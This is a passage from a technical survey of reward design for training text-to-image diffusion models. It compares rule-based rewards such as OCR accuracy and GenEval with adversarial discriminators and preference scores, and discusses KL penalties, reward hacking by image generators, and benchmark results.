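Adding randomness to an OCR reward wouldn't make it trainable. *Mage-Flow* (2026) bases its reward on PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a neural network that reads text, and sets the sampling temperature to 0 so that the network always outputs the most likely characters. The VeRL-Omni scorer uses a temperature of 0.7 for a similar task. Determinism here is an adjustable setting, and changing it doesn't alter how the edit distance is calculated. Mao and colleagues may use "deterministic" to mean that the rule is fixed in advance. That would be a sound objection, but it concerns the rule's lack of trainable parameters.

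"Non-differentiable" can refer to two derivatives. The derivative $\partial R/\partial x$ describes how the score changes with the image, and $\partial L/\partial \phi$ describes how the discriminator's loss changes with its parameters. An ordinary generative adversarial network uses the first to train the generator and the second to train the discriminator. Adv-GRPO needs only the second, because GRPO trains the generator from the values of the scores. OCR accuracy can therefore be used to train the generator even though it has no image derivative.

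*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains against a discriminator without using the image derivative. It leaves the image generator unchanged and trains a small network to choose the generator's settings at each step, such as how strongly the image should follow the prompt. The discriminator is trained at the same time to tell real images from generated ones, and its estimated probability that an image is real is the reward. The small network learns through proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, needs only the reward's value.

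Even a rule that is differentiable with respect to the image can't serve as a discriminator if it has no trainable parameters. The differentiable version of the JPEG algorithm mentioned earlier can train a generator directly, but it can't learn to tell reference images from generated ones.

| Reward | Same score every time? | Usable derivative with respect to the image? | Parameters for a discriminator to learn with? |
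|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore in Adv-GRPO | Yes, between updates | Yes, but GRPO doesn't use it | Yes |
| File size from the differentiable JPEG algorithm | Yes | Yes | No |
| OCR accuracy, text reader at temperature 0 | Yes | No | Not in the edit distance |
| OCR accuracy, text reader at temperature 0.7 | No | No | Not in the edit distance |

Rules contain some adjustable numbers, such as GenEval's confidence thresholds. Gradient descent can't tune these numbers because the score jumps as they change, but people can set a few of them by hand, as Ghosh and colleagues did with the threshold for counting. The bigger problem is that a few thresholds can't capture the many ways a generated image differs from a reference image.

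### Two signs that read "OPEN"

More parameters would not resolve a deeper conflict between the two aims. Suppose a prompt asks for a shop door with a sign that reads "OPEN". Qwen-Image supplies a reference image, SD3 generates its own version, and both signs are spelled correctly. OCR accuracy should be 1 for both. The discriminator's loss favours quite different scores:

| Score for the reference image | Score for the generated image | Loss |
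|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The rule requires scores close to 1 for both images, but those scores give by far the highest loss of the three. Training therefore lowers the generated image's score even though its spelling is correct. To do this without also lowering the reference image's score, the discriminator has to use some other difference between the images, such as the lighting, the typeface or the texture of the door. A developer may want this, because it trains the generator to improve the lighting, but the score no longer measures whether the sign is spelled correctly.

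A discriminator's score also depends on what the generator currently produces. In the DualHeads method, the reference head is a discriminator of this kind. Zhu and colleagues show that its ideal output, leaving out the prompt and the noise level, is

$$D^*(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the densities of the reference images and of the generator's images. To see what this implies, suppose that 20% of the reference images have white letters on a red board, that 5% of the generated images do, and that the two sets are otherwise alike within this group. An image of this type is then four times as common among the reference images, and the ideal discriminator gives it a probability of 0.80 of being one. If the generator later puts white letters on a red board in 60% of its images, the probability falls to 0.25. The OCR reward for a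 correctly spelled sign is 1 in both cases.

This dependence is useful in adversarial training because it discourages the generator from producing the same sign every time, but it would make a rule useless for measuring progress. Flow-GRPO's increase in text accuracy from 59% to 92% is meaningful only because the same rule produced both figures.

A discriminator also does not reward the generator for spelling better than the reference images. If 10% of the reference signs are misspelled, a generator that matches the references perfectly also misspells 10% of its signs. The ideal discriminator then gives every image a 0.5 probability of being a reference image, including those with misspelled signs. The OCR reward still favours correct spelling.

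For the same reason, the trigger in Adv-GRPO would be misleading for OCR accuracy. Suppose the reference images average 0.90 and the generated images reach 0.95. With PickScore, Mao and colleagues would suspect reward hacking. With OCR accuracy, the generator may just spell better than Qwen-Image, and penalising its higher score would undo real progress.

### Retraining the recognition networks

OCR accuracy and GenEval do have trainable parameters, because they rely on an OCR network and an object detector, each with millions of them. Developers can retrain these networks during the run, using a loss on the networks' probabilities before the software turns them into characters or counts. The labels determine whether the retrained networks still provide a useful measurement.

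If the labels are "reference" and "generated", the OCR network has to lower the score of the generated "OPEN" sign. The edit distance depends only on the characters it receives, so the network can lower the score only by misreading the sign. If it outputs "OPFN", for example, the reward drops to 0.75, but training has introduced an error into the transcription. An object detector trained this way would likewise learn to miss giraffes in generated images.

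If the labels are correct transcriptions, the reward still measures text accuracy after retraining. TextPecker learned from hand-marked letters in generated images, and developers could repeat such training with the current generator's latest mistakes. Both "OPEN" signs would keep the label "OPEN", so the labels would not conflict. Developers could then adapt the reward to new kinds of generated images without turning it into a discriminator. However, every round would need new labels. Scores from before and after an update would also not be strictly comparable, so measuring progress would require a separate, unchanged scorer.

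Rewards that use a trained model to read the image differ in how easily people can check them. The Mage-Flow reward still follows a formula, so anyone with the transcription can recompute it. Each requested text scores 1 if it appears in the transcription, and otherwise 1 minus the edit distance divided by the text's length. The reward is the average of these scores. If a prompt asks for "OPEN" and "CLOSED" and the image shows "OPEN" and "CLOSE", the reward is $(1 + 0.83)/2 \approx 0.92$.

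*WeLM-Image* (2026) departs further from the original rule. A trained vision-language model makes several judgements about the text, and software combines them into a reward. The reward also penalises any visible text when the prompt is labelled as incompatible with text, an error that ordinary OCR accuracy isn't designed to catch. But anyone checking this reward would have to check the model's judgements as well as the calculation.

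Another option is to keep the recognition network for its measurements and train a discriminator on top of them. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, do this for motion in generated videos. A pre-trained network estimates the velocity $\mathbf{u}$ at which each point of the picture moves. From this, the software computes how much the brightness $I$ changes along the path of the motion:

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I .$$

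If an object keeps its brightness as it moves, $\delta$ is 0. Training with a fixed rule that minimises $\delta$ produced blurry, static videos. A still picture satisfies this rule perfectly, whereas real videos have nonzero values because of changing light and camera noise. Ye and colleagues therefore train a discriminator to tell the pattern of $\delta$ in real videos from the pattern in generated ones, and keep updating it while the generator trains. As in GRPO, no gradient passes from the discriminator to the generator. The discriminator's scores determine how strongly each generated video affects the generator's update. The generator also trains on real videos with the ordinary denoising loss.

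A similar discriminator for text could take an OCR network's internal features as input. It would probably learn to detect whether lettering resembles that in the reference images. This could reduce malformed letters, but "OPEN" and "OPNE" in the same typeface might get nearly the same score.

### Networks that imitate a rule

A network can also learn to predict the score that a rule would give. Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, did this for the edit distance. *FEDS* (2021) describes how the learned version works. A text recogniser outputs a table $\hat z$ with a probability for every character at every position. The correct text is written in the same format as a table $\hat y$ of ones and zeros. A small network $h$ turns both tables into vectors, and training adjusts $h$ until the distance between the vectors is close to the edit distance:

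$$\|h(\hat z) - h(\hat y)\|_2 \approx \text{edit distance}.$$

Unlike the edit distance, the left-hand side changes gradually with the character probabilities. Patel and colleagues used it to fine-tune a text recogniser, which reduced the total edit distance by up to 39%. The approximation was therefore good enough to train with, but the experiment involved no image generator, which would need a gradient that also passes through the recogniser.

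MetricGAN is closer to adversarial training. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, trained a generator to remove noise from speech recordings. They wanted to improve two standard scores, PESQ for sound quality and STOI for intelligibility. PESQ is a complicated procedure that is not fully differentiable. An ordinary discriminator for this task would learn to output 1 for clean recordings and 0 for the generator's output. Fu and colleagues replaced the 0 with the actual score:

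$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[(D(y,y) - 1)^2 + (D(G(x),y) - Q(G(x),y))^2\big].$$

Here $x$ is the noisy recording, $y$ is the clean one, $G(x)$ is the generator's output, and $Q$ is the PESQ or STOI score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The generator then learns from the gradient of $D$. Fu and colleagues remark that "evaluator" might be a better name for $D$ than "discriminator".

Their experiment compares the two kinds of labels directly. The figures are averages over five noise levels:

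| Training method | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| None (noisy recordings) | 1.628 | 0.702 |
| Distance to an ideal output | 2.033 | 0.753 |
| The same, plus an ordinary discriminator | 2.002 | 0.751 |
| Policy gradient with PESQ as the reward | 2.098 | 0.743 |
| MetricGAN with PESQ | 2.133 | 0.760 |
| MetricGAN with STOI | 2.025 | 0.768 |

The discriminator that imitated PESQ improved both scores, while the ordinary one improved neither. In a small listening test, 15 people also preferred MetricGAN trained on PESQ to the two methods without PESQ or STOI labels. The last row shows that a discriminator that imitates a metric also takes on its narrow focus. Training on STOI gave the best STOI score but a slightly worse PESQ score than training without an imitated metric.

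An imitation is reliable only for examples similar to its training data. Fu and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two networks. In each round, the generator produces new speech, the real metric scores it, $D$ learns to predict these scores, and the generator trains on the updated $D$'s scores. *MetricGAN+* (2021) explains that a fixed imitation fails because the generator easily produces outputs that raise the estimated score while lowering the true one. It improves $D$'s training by adding noisy recordings and reusing speech from earlier rounds.

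DualHeads applies the same idea to OCR accuracy and GenEval. Its two heads have the same architecture and type of loss and differ only in their labels. The reference head's labels depend on where an image came from, and the reward head's depend on the rule's score. If both "OPEN" signs were in the reward head's training data for the same prompt, they would get the same label. The conflict in the earlier example therefore comes from the labels, and a neural network can avoid it by learning from the rule's scores.

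The reward head doesn't reproduce OCR accuracy, because the same OCR reward gets a lower label in a good group of images than in a poor one. Its output therefore can't replace the accuracy figure in a progress report, whereas MetricGAN's $D$ is trained to predict scores on the metric's own scale.

The options preserve different amounts of what makes a rule easy to check:

| Change to the rule | What people can still check | What the change loses |
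|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reader on correct transcriptions | Whether each transcription matches its image | Exact comparability with earlier scores |
| Retrain the reader to separate reference images from generated ones | Only the arithmetic | A trustworthy transcription |
| Train a discriminator on the reader's features | Whether it classifies images correctly by origin | A correct score for each image |
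| Imitate the rule's score | Whether the prediction matches the rule's score | Exactness, especially on unfamiliar images |
| Imitate the rule's ranking within a group | Whether the order matches the rule's order | The original scale |

Both kinds of imitation still need the rule to supply labels throughout training, and they learn its mistakes along with its scores.

### Training on perturbed images

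In the other common sense of the term, adversarial training makes a classifier robust. The opponent is then a small change $\delta$ to the input, chosen to cause as much error as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ are the classifier's parameters, $\ell$ is its loss, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. This kind of training uses no reference images. Finding $\delta$ usually means following the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, so the training normally needs the image derivative that Adv-GRPO does not require.

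Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, connect robustness with reward hacking. They consider methods that backpropagate through a preference reward, and they compare reward hacking to an attack on a classifier: the generator finds small changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Making the reward model itself robust would require a larger model and more labelled data. They leave it unchanged and instead train the generator on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image, which they estimate with a single step against the gradient:

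$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right).$$

For small $\rho$, this is approximately $r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$. With $\rho = 0.01$, an image with a reward of 0.90 and a gradient of size 20 gets about 0.70, while an image with a reward of 0.85 and a gradient of size 2 gets about 0.83. The method favours images whose high scores don't depend on exact pixel values. A similar adjustment perturbs the generator's parameters.

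The method clearly helped AlignProp, which backpropagates through the reward. On one set of prompts, it raised HPSv2.1, a score from the same family as the reward, from 24.93 to 32.02. It also raised PickScore, which was not used in training, from 20.21 to 21.53. Without the method, AlignProp had reduced PickScore below the original model's 20.55. Kim and Sim also found that the reward's sensitivity to small changes correlated at −0.80 with PickScore during a training run. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, because two quantities that both drift during training can correlate without one causing the other. Their human study had 17 participants, which they consider too few for firm conclusions.

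In its original form, this approach fails for OCR accuracy because the gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so the formula divides 0 by 0 and gives no direction for the step. But scoring several slightly altered copies of an image can test a rule's robustness without a gradient. If the OCR program reads "OPEN" in two blurred copies and "OPFN" in two others, the average reward is 0.875 instead of 1. Kim and Sim mention averaging over random noise as an alternative to their step, and leave the extension to policy-based reinforcement learning for future work. Such an average would require more OCR runs, and it might strengthen the tendency towards large, bold letters, since these remain legible after blurring.

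### Fixed rules and exploitation

A generator can't corrupt a fixed rule, because nothing it produces changes the rule. But it can still exploit the rule just by finding images that the rule scores too highly, and the rule will keep overscoring those images for the rest of the run.

Ni and colleagues tuned the settings of an image generator to improve its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images using features from a frozen recognition network. They reached a good FID of 2.56, but the images could still look poor. With a frozen preference reward, the images became similar in style. Both observations rest mainly on example images, so they don't show how large the problem was. Hong and colleagues report a more general weakness. In their experiments with rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt, training kept producing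 malformed structures that none of the rewards penalised.

A deterministic reward may be easier to exploit than one that randomises what it checks, although determinism doesn't prevent adversarial training. SHIFT follows randomly chosen points through each video, and Ye and colleagues argue that this works like combining many different tests. But randomising helps only if some of the tests can detect the defect. For example, reading a random half of the letters on a sign would never reveal that the background had disappeared.

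### What a discriminator can learn by mistake

Updating the reward model can close some of these gaps, but a discriminator can learn the wrong distinction. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in video generation. Its reward model scores partly denoised videos in latent space, the generator's compressed internal format, before conversion to pixels.

Su and colleagues first kept the reward model fixed. Over 1,000 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while benchmark scores fell from 68.1 to 27.8 for the amount of motion and from 67.9 to 64.2 for image quality. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.753 and real ones at 0.554. They conclude that the generator had moved to a kind of output that was missing from the reward model's training examples.

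CORE therefore updates the reward model on the generator's latest videos, up to ten times for each generator update. But Su and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns "realness" instead of quality. It can succeed by detecting traces of the generation process that no viewer would notice. The generator then learns to remove these traces without necessarily improving its videos.

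Their remedy is to add real videos of low quality, for example with static or unstable motion. If $\ell$ is the reward model's score before conversion to a probability, $\hat x$ a generated video, $x^+$ a good real video and $x^-$ a poor real video, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)})\big] + 0.5\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)})\big].$$

The first term is small if good real videos score well above generated ones, and the second is small if they score well above poor real ones. Since both videos in the second term are real, the reward model can't tell them apart by looking for traces of generation. The second term also remains informative when generated videos are hard to distinguish from real ones. The loss doesn't directly compare generated videos with poor real ones, so the model must infer their order from what it has learned about quality.

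Updating the reward model was not enough to keep training stable. In two runs that trained the generator only to reach a high reward score, the motion score rose to between 84 and 90, then collapsed to between 17 and 19. The videos had become almost static, which improved their scores for consistency between frames. Su and colleagues trace the failure to the fixed target of 0.9. The reward model could barely separate real from generated videos and gave both about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the loss kept pushing it toward a higher score. They replaced the target with the score of a real video for the same prompt, which generated videos reached on 44% of the training steps. They also added a term that keeps the reward model's internal features similar for the real and generated videos.

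The evidence for the complete method is mixed. In the main results, it averages 84.05 over six benchmark scores, compared with 81.38 for the original model. But the paper's appendix lists two runs with the same generator objective at the same training step, which average only about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model. The argument about realness is convincing in principle, but this experiment doesn't test it separately. The comparisons vary the generator's objective but not the reward model's training data, so they don't show how much the poor real videos contributed.

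The same mistake could occur in Adv-GRPO, where the positive examples are images from Qwen-Image. A discriminator could learn to recognise Qwen-Image's colours or fine textures, and the generator would then gain reward by copying them. For text, the equivalent of CORE's remedy would be to include misspelled Qwen-Image signs, such as one that reads "OPNE", as negative examples. Both kinds of sign would then come from the same model, so the discriminator would have to use the spelling to separate them. Someone would first have to sort the correct signs from the misspelled ones, and for thousands of images the easiest way is to use an OCR program and an edit distance.

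## What training mainly on a rule gains and costs

Training on a fixed rule can greatly improve the ability that the rule measures, and part of the improvement carries over to prompts unlike those in training. Such training also harms qualities that the rule doesn't measure, mainly the look and variety of the images. In the best-documented experiments, a KL penalty prevents most of this damage but lengthens training.

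### Gains on the trained task

In separate Flow-GRPO runs, Liu and colleagues raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 and its OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. For the OCR run, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a particular text. The GenEval gain varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
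| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Position and counting, the two tasks with the most training prompts, account for almost two thirds of the overall gain. The original model usually drew two requested objects but seldom put them in the right places, so this training probably improved how it arranges objects more than how it draws them.

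The gains also depend on the training method. Liu and colleagues tried simpler ways of using the same scores, such as fine-tuning on the best image in each group or training on pairs of the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO did better than all of them on GenEval and PickScore.

### Image quality with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues checked for side effects by generating images for DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts, and scoring them with five networks. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image is, and DeQA measures distortion, damaged texture and similar faults. The other three, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward, are preference scores. In the table, "task score" means the score on test prompts for the task the model was trained on.

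| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| OCR | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
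| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, training on either rule lowered all five scores. GenEval training did more harm, lowering DeQA by 1.30, compared with 0.41 for OCR. With the penalty, DeQA hardly changed, the aesthetic score fell slightly, and all three preference scores rose. The task scores were almost the same with or without it, so the model could learn to count and spell without that loss of quality.

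The penalty might simply slow training down, in which case stopping an unpenalised run early would work just as well. The table doesn't include the unpenalised models at earlier stages, so it can't rule this out. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation based on their learning curves. They report that, with a suitable penalty, the model eventually reaches the same reward and keeps its image quality, but they acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs for some prompts.

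Zhang and colleagues report a larger loss of technical quality from training Flow-GRPO on the OCR reward than the original experiment did. Their DeQA score fell from 4.07 before training to 3.92 after 720 steps, and was 3.83 at the best OCR accuracy of 0.92. In the original experiment with the penalty, the score only fell to 4.06. Different training settings may explain the gap. The three preference scores rose in Zhang and colleagues' results while DeQA fell, so a preference score can miss a loss of technical quality.

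### Transfer to other objects, counts and prompts

A high score on GenEval's test prompts could mean that the model has only learned to handle certain objects and phrases. Liu and colleagues checked this by training on 60 object categories and testing on 20 others. The score on the new categories rose from 0.64 to 0.90, with position improving from 0.26 to 0.84 and attribute binding from 0.47 to 0.77. The model therefore learned something general about arranging and colouring objects. However, the new categories were missing only from this stage of training, and the original model could already draw them well, with a single-object score of 0.96.

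Counting transferred less well. Training on requests for two to four objects raised accuracy on requests for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48, but the model still got more than half of those images wrong.

Both tests used GenEval's scorer. T2I-CompBench++, a broader benchmark with different kinds of objects and relations, gives more independent evidence. Liu and colleagues used it to test the model trained on GenEval:

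| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Two-dimensional position | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Three-dimensional position | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

Two-dimensional position, the category closest to the training prompts, improved most. Shape and three-dimensional position also improved, although GenEval checks neither. The texture score fell by about 0.01, too little to show that training harmed texture, but the GenEval reward didn't improve it. Zhang and colleagues obtained similar or slightly better results with OP-GRPO in the other six categories but didn't report texture.

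### The effect of one reward on the others

Zheng and colleagues tested the released Flow-GRPO models on each other's tasks. Their comparison includes two sets of results for the original SD3.5-M, with and without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the network predicts one direction with the prompt, $v(x_t, c)$, and another without it, $v(x_t, \varnothing)$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

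$$v_{\text{guided}} = v(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\,v(x_t,c) - v(x_t,\varnothing)\,\big].$$

With $w = 1$, the guided prediction equals the prediction with the prompt, and a larger $w$ increases the prompt's influence. Guidance requires two network evaluations per step, or 80 for an image made in 40 steps.

| Model | Guidance | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
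| Original SD3.5-M | No | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Original SD3.5-M | Yes | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Trained on GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Trained on OCR | Yes | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Trained on PickScore | Yes | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 5.90 | 1.29 |

The baseline greatly affects how large an improvement looks. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98, but guidance alone raises it from 0.24 to 0.63. For someone who would normally use guidance, the gain is 0.35 rather than 0.74. The trained model also no longer needs guidance, so it generates each image with half as many network evaluations.

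Training on either rule, OCR accuracy or GenEval, slightly raised the score on the other compared with the original model using guidance. Aesthetic and HPSv2.1 scores barely changed, so specializing did no obvious damage elsewhere. Training on PickScore greatly raised preference and aesthetic scores and also improved spelling, but it lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54. This may be because people choosing between two images often prefer the more attractive one, even if it has the wrong number of objects.

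The preference scores may overstate the quality of images from the model trained on PickScore. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with the networks they used to measure quality, which would explain why quality did not appear to drop without a KL penalty. The images in that run did lose variety, converging on a single style and looking nearly identical even when the starting noise differed.

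In a newer experiment, training on a preference reward also did little to improve scores on the two rules. In the DualHeads paper, Zhu and colleagues trained Z-Image-Turbo, a few-step generator, on the preference score HPSv3. That score rose from 11.23 to 13.93, while GenEval went from 0.73 to 0.74 and OCR accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75. The GenEval and OCR scores from before training come from another team's tests, so the small changes may not be real, but there is no sign that the model learned to count or spell better.

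### Results from 2026

By October 2026, researchers had pushed GenEval and OCR accuracy scores close to their maximum. The DualHeads paper compares many methods on SD3.5-M, and the best score on each measure is 0.97. A method called RSM reached it on GenEval, and DiffusionNFT and a related method called AWM reached it on OCR accuracy. DiffusionNFT scored only 0.92 on GenEval in this comparison but 0.98 in its own paper, so differences of a few points between methods may depend on who ran the experiment.

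The drop in sampling steps is more impressive. TDM-R1, which learns a substitute for the non-differentiable reward, scored 0.92 on GenEval and 0.95 on OCR accuracy with four network evaluations per image. Flow-GRPO uses 80 evaluations for similar scores.

Some of the highest OCR scores come with very poor preference scores. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a loss of image quality, but guidance complicates the comparison. The first two rows below are Zheng and colleagues' figures for the original model, and the others come from the DualHeads paper:

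| Model | Guidance | OCR accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD3.5-M | No | 0.12 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 0.204 |
| Original SD3.5-M | Yes | 0.59 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 0.282 |
| AWM | Yes | 0.96 | 5.35 | 0.96 | 0.283 |
| AWM | No | 0.97 | 5.22 | −0.64 | 0.203 |
| DiffusionNFT | No | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 0.196 |

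Without guidance, the original model has an HPSv2.1 score of only 0.204. Compared with that, AWM hardly changed the images' general quality, and DiffusionNFT reduced it somewhat. Without guidance, both still score far below the guided original's 0.279. The model learned from the OCR reward to spell without guidance, but it didn't learn the other things that guidance provides, so for a user the result is still worse than the guided original in every respect except spelling.

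Training on GenEval without guidance had a broader effect. DiffusionNFT reached an ImageReward of 0.63 and an HPSv2.1 score of 0.253, closing most of the gap between the original model's scores without and with guidance. Neither rule measures quality directly, but GenEval's is broader, which may explain the difference. An image must contain clear, recognisable objects to pass GenEval, whereas a legible sign is enough for the OCR reward.

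### Why qualities outside the rule change

GRPO can change the background of an image even though the rule never checks it. Suppose that half of the bakery signs in a large group have a plain background and half have a busy one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the reward is 1 for a correct reading and 0 otherwise, and that the OCR program reads 90% of the signs on plain backgrounds correctly but only 70% of the others. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a correctly read sign has an advantage of +0.5 and a misread one has −2. On average, this gives the following advantages:

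| Background | Share read correctly | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | +0.25 |
| Busy | 70% | −0.25 |

Training therefore makes plain backgrounds more likely, although the prompt specified only a sign. The same may happen with GenEval, because a detector can find an object more easily if nothing overlaps it. In Zhu and colleagues' hand-picked examples, several models trained on GenEval draw isolated objects on plain backgrounds.

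Training can also change qualities that the rule doesn't score. If an image with a correctly spelled sign happens to have an ugly sky, rewarding that image can make ugly skies more likely. Over thousands of updates, these shifts can add up to a noticeable change unless the KL penalty limits them.

The theory also suggests why rules and preference rewards have different side effects. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal trained generator produces images with the probability

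$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ here is the original model's distribution. This is the standard solution, which Zhu and colleagues also use as the starting point for DualHeads. For any two images, it implies

$$\frac{p^*(x_1 \mid c)}{p^*(x_2 \mid c)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2 \mid c)}\; e^{\,(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c))/\beta}.$$

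Suppose the original model generates painted signs and neon signs equally often. If both are spelled correctly, each gets an OCR reward of 1, so the exponential factor is the same for both and the ideal generator keeps them equally common. A preference reward seldom gives two images exactly the same score. If it gives the neon sign 0.80 and the painted one 0.60, and $\beta = 0.05$, neon signs become $e^4 \approx 55$ times as common as painted ones.

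Without the penalty, an ideal generator only has to maximise the reward. Many different images share the top score under a rule, so the reward doesn't favour a good-looking correct image over an ugly one, and the generator could even repeat a single image. A preference reward usually scores one style highest, which pushes the generator to abandon the others. This fits the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where the unpenalised models lost quality under the rules and variety under PickScore. However, they show the loss of variety with example images and don't measure it, and real training only approximates the ideal solution.

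An experiment with DualHeads shows how little the OCR reward constrains style. Zhu and colleagues trained one model with reference images from SD3.5-M and another with more photographic ones from Google's Nano Banana. The two models produced images in different styles, but both reached an OCR accuracy of 0.92.

### Malformed objects under different rewards

Hong and colleagues looked for faults that several kinds of reward have in common. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Training took about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

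- HPS, a preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that can search for objects named in a text
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward, used alone, mainly improved scores of its own kind. In the smaller model, training on the detector lowered the aesthetic, preference and DeQA scores and produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours and less accurate compositions, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

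To find out why training didn't remove these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had the same prompt, and people had judged one image to be free of such faults and the other to be malformed. Several rewards then scored both images:

| Reward | Intact image scored higher | Equal scores | Malformed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
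| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

HPS scored the intact image higher only slightly more often than chance, and Aesthetic Score more often scored the malformed image higher. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, but when the scores differed, it scored the intact image higher 78% of the time. In GRPO, images with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the detector usually doesn't steer training toward either image. A reward that scores the malformed image higher, however, makes that fault more likely.

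The study didn't include OCR accuracy or the GenEval scorer. The closest reward it did include was Grounding DINO, and those results probably extend to GenEval, which also relies on an object detector. They extend only partly to OCR accuracy, which discourages badly malformed letters but doesn't penalize a malformed hand holding a sign unless the hand covers the text.

The evidence that training made these faults worse is weaker than the examples suggest. Hong and colleagues built a detector for malformed structures and found that none of the rewards meaningfully improved the detector's score during training. The rewards therefore failed to fix the problem, but the paper's definition of reward hacking requires performance on the true objective to get worse. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as a judge, training on Grounding DINO raised the smaller model's realism score from 0.355 to 0.410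 and lowered the larger model's from 0.547 to 0.517. Perhaps the smaller model had more to gain from drawing recognisable objects.

### The case for and against a rule as the main reward

Training data for a rule-based reward takes very little work to produce. Software can write the prompts, and nobody has to collect or label images for the reward, although people did that earlier to train the recognition networks it uses. A preference reward needs a large set of human choices, which may become outdated as generators improve.

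People can also check whether a rule scored an image correctly, whereas a PickScore of 22.4 comes with no explanation. This makes a rule's errors easier to find, though only if someone looks for them.

Another advantage of a rule is that it doesn't reproduce the taste of a group of annotators. The model trained on PickScore without a penalty shows how strongly that taste can influence the images. But the recognition networks used to apply a rule can introduce other biases, such as toward large, plain lettering or objects seen from familiar angles. These biases are arguably worse than the annotators' taste, because nobody finds such images more attractive.

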